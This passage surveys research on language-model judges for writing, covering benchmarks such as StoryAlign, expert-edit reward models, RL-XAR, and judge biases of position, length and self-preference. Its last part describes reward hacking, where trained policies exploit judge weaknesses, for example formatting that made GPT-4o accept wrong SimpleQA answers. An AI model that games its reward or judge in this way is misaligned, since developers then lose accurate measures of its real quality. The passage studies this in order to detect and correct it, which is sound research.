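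*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test with 1,133 items. Each item has a premise and four stories, and the judge has to pick the best story, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Four language models wrote most of the stories, and people wrote some of the stories for about 250 premises. Another set of four models scored the model-written stories for coherence, creativity, characterization, fluency and relevance, and ranked them by an overall score.

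The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure how closely these rankings agreed. Four stories form six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67 if two rankings disagree on one pair and (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33 if they disagree on two. When the average tau fell below 0.6, people ranked the stories themselves. Otherwise the models' majority choice became the label, and people only verified it. Approving a proposed answer is easier than reaching one independently, so these labels may still partly reflect the models' preferences.

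| Judge | Coherence (%) | Creativity (%) | Fluency (%) | All items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork (27 billion parameters) | 36.6 | 29.8 | 40.0 | 32.7 |
| ArmoRM | 52.4 | 48.8 | 56.4 | 49.7 |
| GPT-4o | 63.4 | 63.7 | 73.3 | 66.3 |
| StoryReward (8 billion, built on Qwen3) | 77.5 | 78.8 | 74.2 | 75.0 |

GPT-4o was the best existing judge that Xia and colleagues tried. Their own scalar judge, StoryReward, was hardly better than GPT-4o on items decided by fluency, but it was about 14 points better on coherence and 15 on creativity. The starting model mattered a great deal, since a version built on Llama 3.1 with the same training data scored only 61.4%.

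About 30,000 of StoryReward's roughly 100,000 training pairs train the judge on story structure. Xia and colleagues took a human story and had a model damage one part of it, for example by rewriting the ending so that it no longer followed from the plot. The damaged version still reads smoothly, so the judge can't rely on grammar or vocabulary. Another 6,000 pairs come from readership figures on a Chinese literary site. For about 10,000 more, two models continued a story, and the preferred continuation came from the model that could see what the human author had written. A language model labeled the remaining pairs, which are more than half of the total, even though StoryReward is meant to judge human taste.

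The damaged stories also allow a shortcut. A model wrote the bad endings, so the judge might learn to spot a model's prose and ignore the plot. Xia and colleagues found that existing judges do worse when the best story is by a person, and that StoryReward does better on such items. Either good taste or the shortcut could explain this. In a further experiment, Llama 3.1 wrote all the stories, 16 for each of about 100 premises, so spotting human prose couldn't have helped. Human annotators ranked the stories. When StoryReward and another judge each picked one, StoryReward's pick was the worse one less than 30% of the time. This makes it less likely that the shortcut explains the whole gain.

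### Experts' edits

A vote for a whole story reflects its plot, humor, pace and prose together. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and Chien-Sheng Wu isolate the prose by using edits from professional writers. A writer revises a passage generated by a language model, perhaps by cutting a cliché or a sentence that explains what the reader already understands. The original and the edited version form a preference pair. Since both describe the same events, the label mostly reflects how well the passage is written.

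The Writing Quality Reward Model, the judge trained on this kind of data, can improve a draft without further training of the policy. A language model writes several revisions, the judge scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Nine experienced writers compared the results and preferred the judge's selections more often than not, especially when the scores were far apart. The panel was small, but its members were the kind of readers whose taste the judge is meant to learn.

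That taste doesn't carry over to other tests. The Writing Quality Reward Model scored 24.0% on StoryAlign's four-way choices, where guessing would score 25%. Transfer also fails in the other direction. When Fein and colleagues ran their Reddit judge on the five public tests from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, it chose correctly in 2,463 of 4,736 pairs, or 52%. On the set of expert edits it scored 47.8%.

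Both judges may be good at what they learned. A judge trained on an editor's cuts learns which of two similar sentences is better, but not whether the story's ending is satisfying. One trained on Reddit votes learns which story people enjoyed, though they may have enjoyed it despite its clichés. If a developer treats either judge's score as a measure of overall writing quality and trains a policy on it, the policy will improve at one part of quality and could easily get worse at the other.

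### Defining and measuring "slop"

"Slop" is now the common word for what these editors remove. Oxford shortlisted it for 2024 word of the year, in the sense of low-quality, unwanted material from language models. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people who work in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy what they meant by the word. From the answers, they identified seven kinds of fault: low density (too little content for the length), irrelevance, factual errors, bias, repetitive or formulaic structure, incoherence and the wrong tone.

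Three professional copy editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries. For each text, they decided whether it was slop overall and marked the faulty passages. They agreed reasonably well about where the faults were, with between 64% and 80% of one editor's marked passages overlapping with another's, depending on the pair. They hardly agreed on whether a text was slop, with Cohen's kappa ranging from −0.12 to 0.11. Kappa can look too low when a label is uncommon, and the editors called only about a third of the texts slop, but a measure that allows for this still gave no more than 0.21.

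The editors seem to have noticed much the same faults but tolerated different numbers of them. Texts with more marked passages were more likely to be labeled slop, and the decisive faults depended on the text's purpose. Irrelevance and tone mattered in news, while factual errors and poor structure mattered in short answers.

Language models did badly at the same task. GPT-5 labeled 8% of the texts as slop, while humans labeled 34%, and its kappa with the human labels was 0.01. Disagreement among the editors probably explains part of this low agreement. Comparing the marked passages is a fairer test, but GPT-5 did poorly there too. People had marked only about 14% of the text it marked.

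These categories come from news and short answers, and they don't fit fiction well. A novelist may digress on purpose or repeat a sentence as a refrain, and a count of irrelevant or repeated passages would penalize both.

### Expert prose as the standard

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Meta, October 2026) uses published expert prose as the standard and looks for whatever sets a model's text apart from it, so it doesn't need a definition of slop. The method is called reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics (RL-XAR).

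They first checked what a policy would learn from ordinary judges. They took well-written computer science papers, removed one section from each, such as the introduction, and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of similar length. The same two models compared the replacements with the originals, in both orders. The judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With a rubric that GPT-5.6 had prepared for each section, the model's version won every time.

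The rubrics turned out to be long checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. The models' sections restated material from all over the paper, so they met more of the criteria. The human authors had left that material out on purpose and lost points for it. RL-XAR tries to repair the rubrics before any training starts:

1. Collect expert texts and split each one into a context and a passage to be written.
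2. Have the current policy write its own version of the passage.
3. Have a language model write a rubric from the context alone. A general instruction, the "meta-prompt", tells it what kind of criteria to write.
4. Have a judge score both passages with the rubric, and subtract the policy's score from the human's.
5. Show another model the meta-prompt, this gap and the worst failures, and ask for a revision that widens the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". Repeat this several times and keep the best meta-prompt.
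6. Train the policy with GRPO, using the rubric scores as rewards.
7. Return to step 2 with the trained policy, and stop when new rubrics can no longer find a gap.

In a small trial on 13 papers, the human sections averaged 3.4 points under the first rubrics and the model's sections averaged 7.6. After the revisions, the human sections averaged 5.0 and the model's 2.7. The revisions replaced the checklists with criteria such as economy, careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose. They couldn't just add requirements because the meta-prompt has a length limit.

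The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, with a much larger Qwen model as the judge. GPT-5.6 judged the final results. The scores are scaled so that the human text always gets 10:

| Writer | Paper sections | Story continuations | Wikipedia sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after RL-XAR | 9.6 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
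| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.3 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 8.9 |

For papers, the researchers used three successive sets of rubrics, training on the first two and keeping the third for evaluation. The table shows each writer's lowest score across the three. After the first round of training, the policy had improved only on the rubrics it had trained on. Its score on those rose from 8.1 to 11.0, but its score on the second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0, and its score on the third stayed at 8.4. After the second round, it scored 9.6 on the third set, level with Claude Opus 5.5. This is the most convincing result for papers, because the policy never trained on those rubrics and the researchers had designed them to expose its remaining faults.

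In the story task, the policy reads part of a public-domain book, stopping mid-scene, and has to continue in the author's voice. The researchers dropped passages that a model could recite from memory. The rise from 2.8 to 8.2 is the largest of the three, but there was only one round, and the test used the same kind of rubrics as the training. The paper experiment shows that scores from such a test can be misleading.

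In the Wikipedia task, the policy gets only an article's title and a section heading. Training raised its score by 1.3 points, but it remained far below the leading models. The researchers suspect that the policy or its training judge was too weak. The task also requires facts that the policy may not know, and a better rubric can't supply them.

The researchers themselves confirmed some of the gains in blind comparisons between the trained model and its untrained version. They preferred the trained model's sections of their own papers by 16 to 2 and its story continuations by 19 to 1. These margins are very unlikely to be luck, but someone who has spent months studying how the two models differ may recognize the trained one's writing. The untrained model also tended to write miniature papers and similes such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth", and neither comparison included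 the human originals or a stronger model.

### Good writing or good imitation

RL-XAR assumes that the expert's passage is better than the model's and builds rubrics that score it higher. A policy that scored 10 would have matched its human examples on those criteria, but it would be writing well only if the criteria measure quality rather than just detect human authorship.

One result suggests that the rubrics measure quality and don't only detect human authorship. The researchers scored well-written, average and poorly written papers against GPT-5.6's version of each. The human versions led by 1.39 points for the well-written papers, 0.95 for the average ones and 0.37 for the poor ones. A rubric that only detected human authorship should have given all three about the same lead. But even the poorly written papers beat GPT-5.6, so either GPT-5.6 writes worse introductions than a weak academic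 writer, or the rubrics give some credit for human authorship itself.

Scores above 10, which supposedly mean that a model writes better than the experts, are a reason for doubt. On the second set of paper rubrics, Muse Spark 1.1, Meta's own model, scored 11.4 and GPT-5.6 scored 11.5, yet Muse Spark was second to last in the overall ranking. The researchers had tuned those rubrics to expose the faults of the policy they were training. Other models don't have the same faults, so they can outscore the human examples without writing better.

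Simple counts from the story experiment show what the judge overlooked:

| Feature | Human authors | Before training | After RL-XAR | After RL-XAR with a reward for surface features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs per passage | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

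The untrained model's sentences were too short. After training, they were far too long, and the model used more semicolons than the authors it was supposed to match. The result looks more like a caricature of old-fashioned literary prose than a faithful imitation. A second reward, computed by a short program that rewards only resemblance to the human writing, brought both counts closer to the human figures without changing the rubric score. So the judge had been giving the same score to sentences of 27 words and sentences of 20.

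Xia and colleagues had a related problem when they trained a judge directly on human versus model stories. The judge learned to separate them very quickly but then judged stories poorly, probably because it could rely on surface differences to tell them apart. RL-XAR's instruction to ignore "superficial tells" is meant to prevent this, but it relies on a language model to identify which differences are superficial.

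Imitation is a large part of continuing someone else's story, but not of writing a new one. For new stories, the training data have a gap that better rubrics may not fill, because the human text wins every pair and no pair shows what an improvement on it would look like. A policy could still surpass its examples on a criterion such as economy, much as an editor can tighten a good writer's paragraph. To test this, researchers would need readers from outside the project to compare the policy's stories with the human originals without knowing which was which. The readers would also need to see many of the policy's stories together, because an excellent continuation can still repeat a plot element that appears in all the others.

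## Known biases of judges and how reliability is measured

A judge's verdict can depend on things unrelated to quality, such as which story comes first in the prompt. Researchers look for these errors by comparing the judge's verdicts with those of people, those of other judges, and its own verdicts on the same outputs in a different order. A poor judge can still do well in any of these comparisons.

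### Accuracy and agreement beyond chance

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the human label, is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Ahmed, Sahai and Leong, in *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, had 14 language models assess feedback that the same 14 models had written on 366 faulty high-school programs. The judges accepted over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the wrong feedback. Suppose a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% assesses 1,000 pieces of feedback, 900 of them correct:

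| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct feedback | 864 | 36 | 900 |
| Wrong feedback | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Total | 939 | 61 | 1,000 |

The judge is right 889 times, an accuracy of 88.9%. But a program that accepted everything would score 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge accepted and rejected at the same rates but at random. In the table, $p_e$ is 0.939 × 0.9 + 0.061 × 0.1 = 0.851, so kappa is only about 0.25. If half of the feedback were wrong, the same judge's accuracy would fall to 60.5%, but its kappa would change little, to 0.21.

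Pairwise tests mostly avoid this problem because researchers can shuffle the order so that "A" and "B" are each right half the time. Chance agreement is then 50% and kappa is twice the accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, to missing ratings and to scales:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. On a 1-to-5 scale with squared differences, a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16, so near misses do little harm.

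Any measure of a judge's agreement with people should be compared with how well people agree with one another. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), the judge's agreement with people, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.36, while agreement between people reached 0.69. The judge's leniency also depended on the examples in its prompt. When most of the examples showed accepted answers, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than people's. Prompts with an equally large majority of rejected answers had no such effect.

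Comparing a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other can also make the judge look too good. The average of several people's ratings is less noisy than one person's ratings, so a judge may match that average better than people match each other even if it is no better than a single rater. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) therefore also tests how well one held-out person matches the pooled scores of the rest. It reports results separately for items where people agreed and items where they didn't. For every criterion in the three benchmarks it covers, more than a third of the items lacked high consensus among people.

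### Why agreement between judges proves little

Trusting several judges where they agree costs less than collecting human labels but, as with ensembles, fails if the judges make the same mistakes. Two judges that always choose the longer story agree 100% of the time, and both are wrong whenever the shorter story is better.

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) measured how closely three AI judges agree. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored outputs from 32 language models on 100 writing tasks. Each judge scored every output at 11 settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, for a total of 105,600 evaluations. The judges' rankings of the 32 models, based on each model's average score, correlated at 0.99. Their scores for single outputs correlated at 0.72, and a stricter measure, which also falls when one judge is more generous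 than another, was 0.67.

Part of this gap is statistical, because averaging 100 scores removes most of the noise, and the 32 models ranged from raw base models to reasoning models, which are easy to tell apart. GRPO has neither advantage, because it compares single outputs that one policy wrote for one prompt. Even 0.72 may overstate reliability for GRPO, since it measures agreement across 100 different tasks. Agreement was also lower on better writing. At the lowest temperature, the stricter measure averaged 0.75 for base models but was 0.38 for DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest scores.

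A shared rubric structure explained much of the agreement. When each judge wrote its own rubric, scores for the outputs of two models correlated at about 0.24. When the judges used the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but still wrote their own criteria, the correlation rose to about 0.62. Song and colleagues therefore attribute about 62% of the agreement to the rubric's structure. Judges can be expected to disagree when they score different qualities, but high agreement under a common rubric does not show that they would assess the same qualities without one.

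One task asked for an investment pitch for an education company in China after 2021. The output projected rapid growth from after-school tutoring, which China had banned companies from offering for profit. Gemini gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3, with praise for its formatting and tone. The researchers then had the judges write down what they knew about the subject, and which biases they might have, before writing a rubric. Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9.

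Across the two models tested, this extra step lowered agreement by 21% to 34%. Song and colleagues conclude that the earlier consensus rested on surface features. But they had no human labels, so more varied rubrics could account for some of the drop. They reply that noise would have lowered agreement everywhere, whereas agreement rose on education and academic tasks and fell on literary ones. However, each of those categories had only 12 to 19 tasks. The pitch is better evidence because the ban is a fact.

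Agreement among judges can also rise without any gain in accuracy. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the rubrics made five judges agree more with each other but not with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that judges' agreement with people depends on the type of question. It reached 88% of the level among the people themselves when judges rated the quality of answers to cultural questions, but only 58% and 66% on two more subjective rubrics.

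### Position

A judge that reads the same two outputs in both orders should choose the same output each time. Its consistency is the share of pairs on which it does so, which researchers can measure without human labels. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position in both orders, and therefore different summaries, on 24% to 53% of pairs.

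The direction of the bias depended on the layout of the prompt. When the article came before the two summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first slot both times for 52 pairs for every one where it chose the second slot both times. When the article came last, it favored the second slot by 3.6 to 1. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the slot next to the article. Zarei and colleagues think that position decides the verdict when a judge can see little difference in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) supports this, since it found position bias mostly on pairs of texts that were close together in a human ranking.

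Position bias also varies by judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) counts the pairs of news summaries on which judges contradicted themselves when the order was swapped. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot both times on 794 pairs and the first slot both times on one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38. Long outputs can make judges less consistent. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, contradicted itself on 78.7% of the pairs in one dataset.

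*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures position bias as the distance between the first slot's share of wins and one half. Across 21 judges, it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B, which chose one slot about 69% of the time. However, a judge that often changes its verdict when the answers are swapped would still score zero if it favored each slot equally often, so this measure can't replace a measure of consistency.

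The usual correction for position bias is to run the judge on both orders of the answers and average the results, which doubles the number of judge calls. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that averaging raised the mean accuracy of 50 judges on eight benchmarks from 57.7% to 62.5%. On LLMBar, where the better-looking answer is the worse one, it lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 45.6%. Position bias had sometimes pushed the judges towards the shorter answer, which was usually right, and averaging removed that push but not their preference for longer answers.

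Another correction is to let the judge call a tie. When Zarei and colleagues allowed this and also made the judge assess each criterion before choosing, contradictions between the two orders fell by 44% to 65%. But a judge can be consistent without being correct, for example by always preferring the longer output.

### Length, format and labels

Longer outputs often contain more information, so a preference for them is partly reasonable. Judges can learn this preference from human raters and then apply it where the extra words add nothing. In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, although the two summaries typically differed in length by only 13 or 14 words.

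They then gave each summary a budget of 10% of the article's length. A program counted the words, sent the model its distance from the target and prompted it to revise, up to 100 times. All but 4 of the 800 summaries came within 10% of the target. The longer summary now won 57% of the time, though the lengths differed by about one word on average. A judge could hardly notice a difference of one word, so something else correlated with length probably explains the remaining advantage.

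A fixed length budget suits summaries better than stories, which may need the extra space. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) use a statistical model to estimate quality together with the effects of position, length and a judge's severity. They argue that collecting more comparisons can't replace correcting for these effects. It is hard to decide how much of longer answers' success is due to bias. If longer answers really are better on some task, removing the whole effect of length would penalize them.

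Format can change a verdict too. *Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, examined 1,830 cases in which human and model judgments clearly conflicted, then tested the features that seemed responsible by rewriting answers, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average, compared with 15.4% for a more professional tone and 8.3% for technical jargon. Some reversals may be fair, since a rewrite can add or lose content. A regression adjustment corrected about 31.8% of the shifts.

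Bias from labels such as dates and sources is easier to deal with, because developers can remove the labels before judging. *The Silent Judge* describes an experiment in which researchers attached invented dates and sources to answers and to LitBench stories. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both strongly favored text dated 2025 over text dated 1950.

### The judge's own text

Judges tend to favor their own writing, possibly because it is familiar. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which judges gave higher scores than people did to text that the judges could easily predict, whether or not the judges had written it. This resembles the typicality bias of human raters.

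Self-preference is hard to measure, since a weak model may choose its own wrong answer only because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. Another model of similar ability might make the same choice without having written the answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses models of matched ability to subtract this effect. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, measured self-preference fell by almost 99% on average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, self-preference remained statistically significant for 7 of the 11 models.

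Greater capability does not seem to reduce a judge's self-preference, and sometimes makes it worse. Yang, Hu and colleagues found this when they tested 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). A developer can choose a judge from a different model family than the policy, but that doesn't help with habits that most language models share.

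### Machine text over human text

In Meta's experiments with paper sections, judges mostly preferred the model's version to the human original. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference and compared it with expert opinion. In that study, 105 researchers made about 3,000 judgments comparing anonymous literature reviews on topics in their fields. They ranked the human drafts first, and AI systems won only 23.0% of decisive comparisons against the human drafts. Qwen3-235B, used as a judge without calibration, ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten.

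The rank correlation between the judge and the experts, calculated from the published ratings for overall usefulness, is 0.64 (the paper reports 0.467), but it rises to 0.97 when the human drafts are left out. So a judge can rank AI systems almost as experts do and still be badly wrong about how those systems compare with people, and a benchmark that contains only machine text cannot detect this error.

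A second judge would not help either. On overall usefulness, Qwen matched the experts 60.6% of the time. If its errors were independent of DeepSeek-V3.2's, the two judges would agree at most 60.6% of the time, even if DeepSeek were always right. They agreed 74.7% of the time. The experts agreed with each other on 86.1% of these comparisons, so noisy expert labels are an unlikely explanation, and the judges probably shared a bias. Zhao and colleagues also see a shared bias in judgments of research suggestions and of how well citations support claims, but the evidence there is weaker because the experts agreed with each other only 55.6% of the time.

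LitJudge corrects judges by adding to their prompts comparisons that experts have already decided, chosen for similar topics or structure, along with research gaps taken from human drafts. This raised Qwen's rank correlation with the experts from 0.467 to 0.792, while the same number of random examples raised it only to 0.634. Newer judges started higher and also improved, with GPT-5.4 going from 0.770 to 0.952 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.809 to 0.976. Since experts usually preferred the human drafts, some of this gain may come from learning to recognize human writing. The ranking has only ten entries, so moving the human drafts back to the top raises the correlation a great deal.

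### Two model families as writers and judges

Training that makes a model's writing more predictable could also make the same model score predictable writing higher when it acts as a judge. A policy that learned to write more originally would then not be rewarded for it. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, because their developers had released a version from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the base model to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it on preference pairs without a separate judge. OLMo-2 also has a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

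The seven versions each wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers measured predictability by having another language model read each story and averaging its surprise per token:

$$S = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $t_i$ is the $i$-th of the story's $n$ tokens and $p$ is the probability the reading model gave it. A lower $S$ means a more predictable story. When the other family's base model read the stories, $S$ was 7.0% to 9.2% lower for those from the trained OLMo-2 versions than for those from the OLMo-2 base model. For Zephyr, the drop was 24% to 25%.

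Each version then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family, in both orders. The researchers used the probabilities that the judge gave to "A" and "B", since a base model can't reliably follow instructions to write a verdict. They fitted the probability of choosing a story as

$$p = a + b\,\Delta S + c\,\Delta \log(\text{length})$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two stories. A negative $b$ means that the judge prefers the more predictable story. When the question was which story was better, $b$ for OLMo-2 moved from −0.057 in the base model to −0.069 in the final one. For Zephyr it moved the other way, from 0.024 to 0.076. The average pair that OLMo-2 judged differed by 0.40 in surprise, so its change amounts to about half a percentage point.

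With ten prompts, the researchers can't rule out a somewhat larger effect. Their upper bound is 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 on the pairs that differ most. The two stories in a pair also came from different training stages, so a judge's preference for predictable stories is hard to separate from a preference for the output of better-trained models. The researchers tried to make pairs that differed only in predictability, but the less predictable stories too often stopped making sense, so a judge may have good reason to reject unpredictable stories.

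The larger problem appeared in a competence check, in which each judge compared 60 stories with copies whose words were in random order. The table shows how often it preferred the intact story:

| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" (%) | Asked which is "better" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 95 | 100 |
| OLMo-2 after SFT | 47 | 97 |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | 47 | 98 |
| OLMo-2 final | 48 | 98 |
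| Zephyr base | 88 | 97 |
| Zephyr after SFT | 13 | 88 |
| Zephyr after DPO | 40 | 98 |

After SFT, Zephyr rated the scrambled story more creative 87% of the time. The researchers suspect that it treated "creative" as "unusual". The other trained judges mostly answered "A" in either order, so their scores average to near 50% across the two orders. Averaging cancels this position bias, but the resulting score still doesn't reflect a comparison of the stories. Replacing one word in the question was enough for every judge to pass.

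A competence check like this is easy to run and needs no human labels, but it sets a low standard. When one of the two stories had been written for a different prompt, the same judges preferred the story written for the given prompt only 50% to 70% of the time, even when asked which was better. A judge that fails the check may still be of some use on real stories, since the trained judges still gave varied answers about creativity on the 200 ordinary pairs.

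Training also strengthened some familiar biases. When asked about creativity, the final versions of both families favored longer stories more than their base models did, and their answers depended more on the order of the stories. When asked which story was better, OLMo-2 increasingly favored the shorter one. A length correction tuned for one question could therefore worsen the answers to another.

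These models are small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters each, so the results may not hold for larger judges. The stories were capped at 220 tokens, so some stopped mid-sentence. Nobody rated the creativity of the stories in the main experiment. No judge read stories written by a model from its own family, so the study doesn't test self-preference.

### A judge's character

Developers now train models to have a particular character, and the same models often serve as judges. Garg (*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, November 2026) had models with different trained characters score identical stories and found that the judge's character shifted the scores. Judges only slightly favored stories by models with their own character or from their own family. Judges from the same family as the model that wrote a story were no better at recognizing that model's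 character.

Adding the same amount to every story's score does no harm in GRPO, but a judge whose character led it to score hopeful stories higher and bleak ones lower would change which rollouts score highest. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, found a similarly selective effect in judgments of arguments. Judges rated a bare assertion 6 or 7 out of 7 for persuasiveness if their training had taught them to believe it, and fine-tuning a model on a fictional character reproduced the bias.

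Order swapping, length control and scrambled stories would not detect such a bias, because the judge would favor the same story in either order and at equal length, and would still reject nonsense. Comparing judges with different characters could reveal it, but only human labels could show which judge is closest to readers' taste.

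## What happens when a model is trained against a judge

Researchers usually measure a judge's biases on texts that nobody wrote to exploit them. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps writing new texts, and training reinforces a high-scoring text just as strongly when the score is undeserved. Over many steps, the policy therefore tends to find outputs that the judge overrates.

### Why a good test score is not enough

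Suppose a judge scores 999 of every 1,000 outputs from the starting model correctly, giving each the 6 it deserves. The remaining output deserves a 2, but the judge gives it a 9. In an idealized form of RLHF, training multiplies each output's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here $r$ is the judge's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

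| | Before training | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of overrated outputs | 0.1% | 29% | 96% |
| Judge's average score | 6.0 | 6.9 | 8.9 |
| Average real quality | 6.0 | 4.8 | 2.2 |

The judge is still right 99.9% of the time on a fixed test made from the starting model's outputs, but on the trained policy's outputs it is right 71% of the time in the first case and 4% in the second.

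Training can reinforce an output that the judge overrates only if the policy produces it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that tests of a judge measure which flawed outputs it accepts, but not how often a policy produces them. In the study, 19 of the starting policy's 174,760 responses, or about 1 in 9,200, fell into any of 14 families of known tricks, so an ordinary test set could easily contain none. At the same rate, a run with 512 rollouts per step, like R1-Zero's, would produce one about every 18 steps.

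GRPO can then reinforce the trick strongly. If seven honest answers to a hard question get 0 and one trick gets 1, the trick's advantage is 2.65. On an easy question where seven of eight rollouts get 1, a trick among those seven has an advantage of only 0.38. So GRPO reinforces the trick most on questions the policy can't yet answer honestly.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a failure that researchers found by accident. Their model seemed to have improved on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but only 6.7% of the responses that the judge, GPT-4o, had marked correct contained the reference answer. The model had learned to use headers, bullet points, bold text and sections labeled "Key context:", and this style led the judge to accept wrong answers. The researchers could confirm the problem because SimpleQA has an answer key, but a judge of short stories could have a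 similar weakness without any key to reveal it.

Some training runs show no sign of hacking. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a judge's rewards against an answer key for 25,600 samples from a small policy over 100 training steps. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. This judge was trained to give probabilities that match how often answers are right, but an ordinary judge in the same experiment also stayed below the true accuracy, by 0.09 to 0.13. Calibration made the reward more accurate, but it can't be the only reason the policy didn't exploit the judge. A run of 100 steps may also be too short for the policy to learn how.

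### The over-optimization law

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured how real quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting model. Human ratings would have been too expensive for this, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference judge. They trained smaller judges on its labels and optimized policies against those. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they found that the reference judge's score for a policy trained with reinforcement learning roughly follows

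$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here $R$ is the gain over the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data (this $\beta$ isn't the penalty strength from the earlier example). The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_{\text{init}}$. To compute it, we divide each output's probability under $\pi$ by its probability under $\pi_{\text{init}}$, take the logarithm, and average over the policy's outputs. A divergence of 20 means that a typical output is about $e^{20}$, or roughly 500 million, times as likely as before. The factor is this large because the probability of a long text is the product of hundreds of word probabilities, so modest changes to each one multiply into a large change overall.

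The gain peaks where the derivative, $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, is zero. This gives $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain at that point is $\beta d^*$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak is at $d^* = e^{1.5} = 4.48$:

| KL divergence | d | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

The formula implies that, whatever its constants, the whole gain disappears once the divergence reaches $e^2$ (about 7.4) times its value at the peak. The training judge's score can keep rising throughout, so a developer who sees only that score can't tell when to stop training.

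In these experiments, larger judges led to a higher peak. The formula is a fit to data from scalar reward models of that period, and it can't hold very close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite. The general pattern of a rise followed by a fall has appeared many times since.

### Reasoning judges and a reference judge that could be fooled

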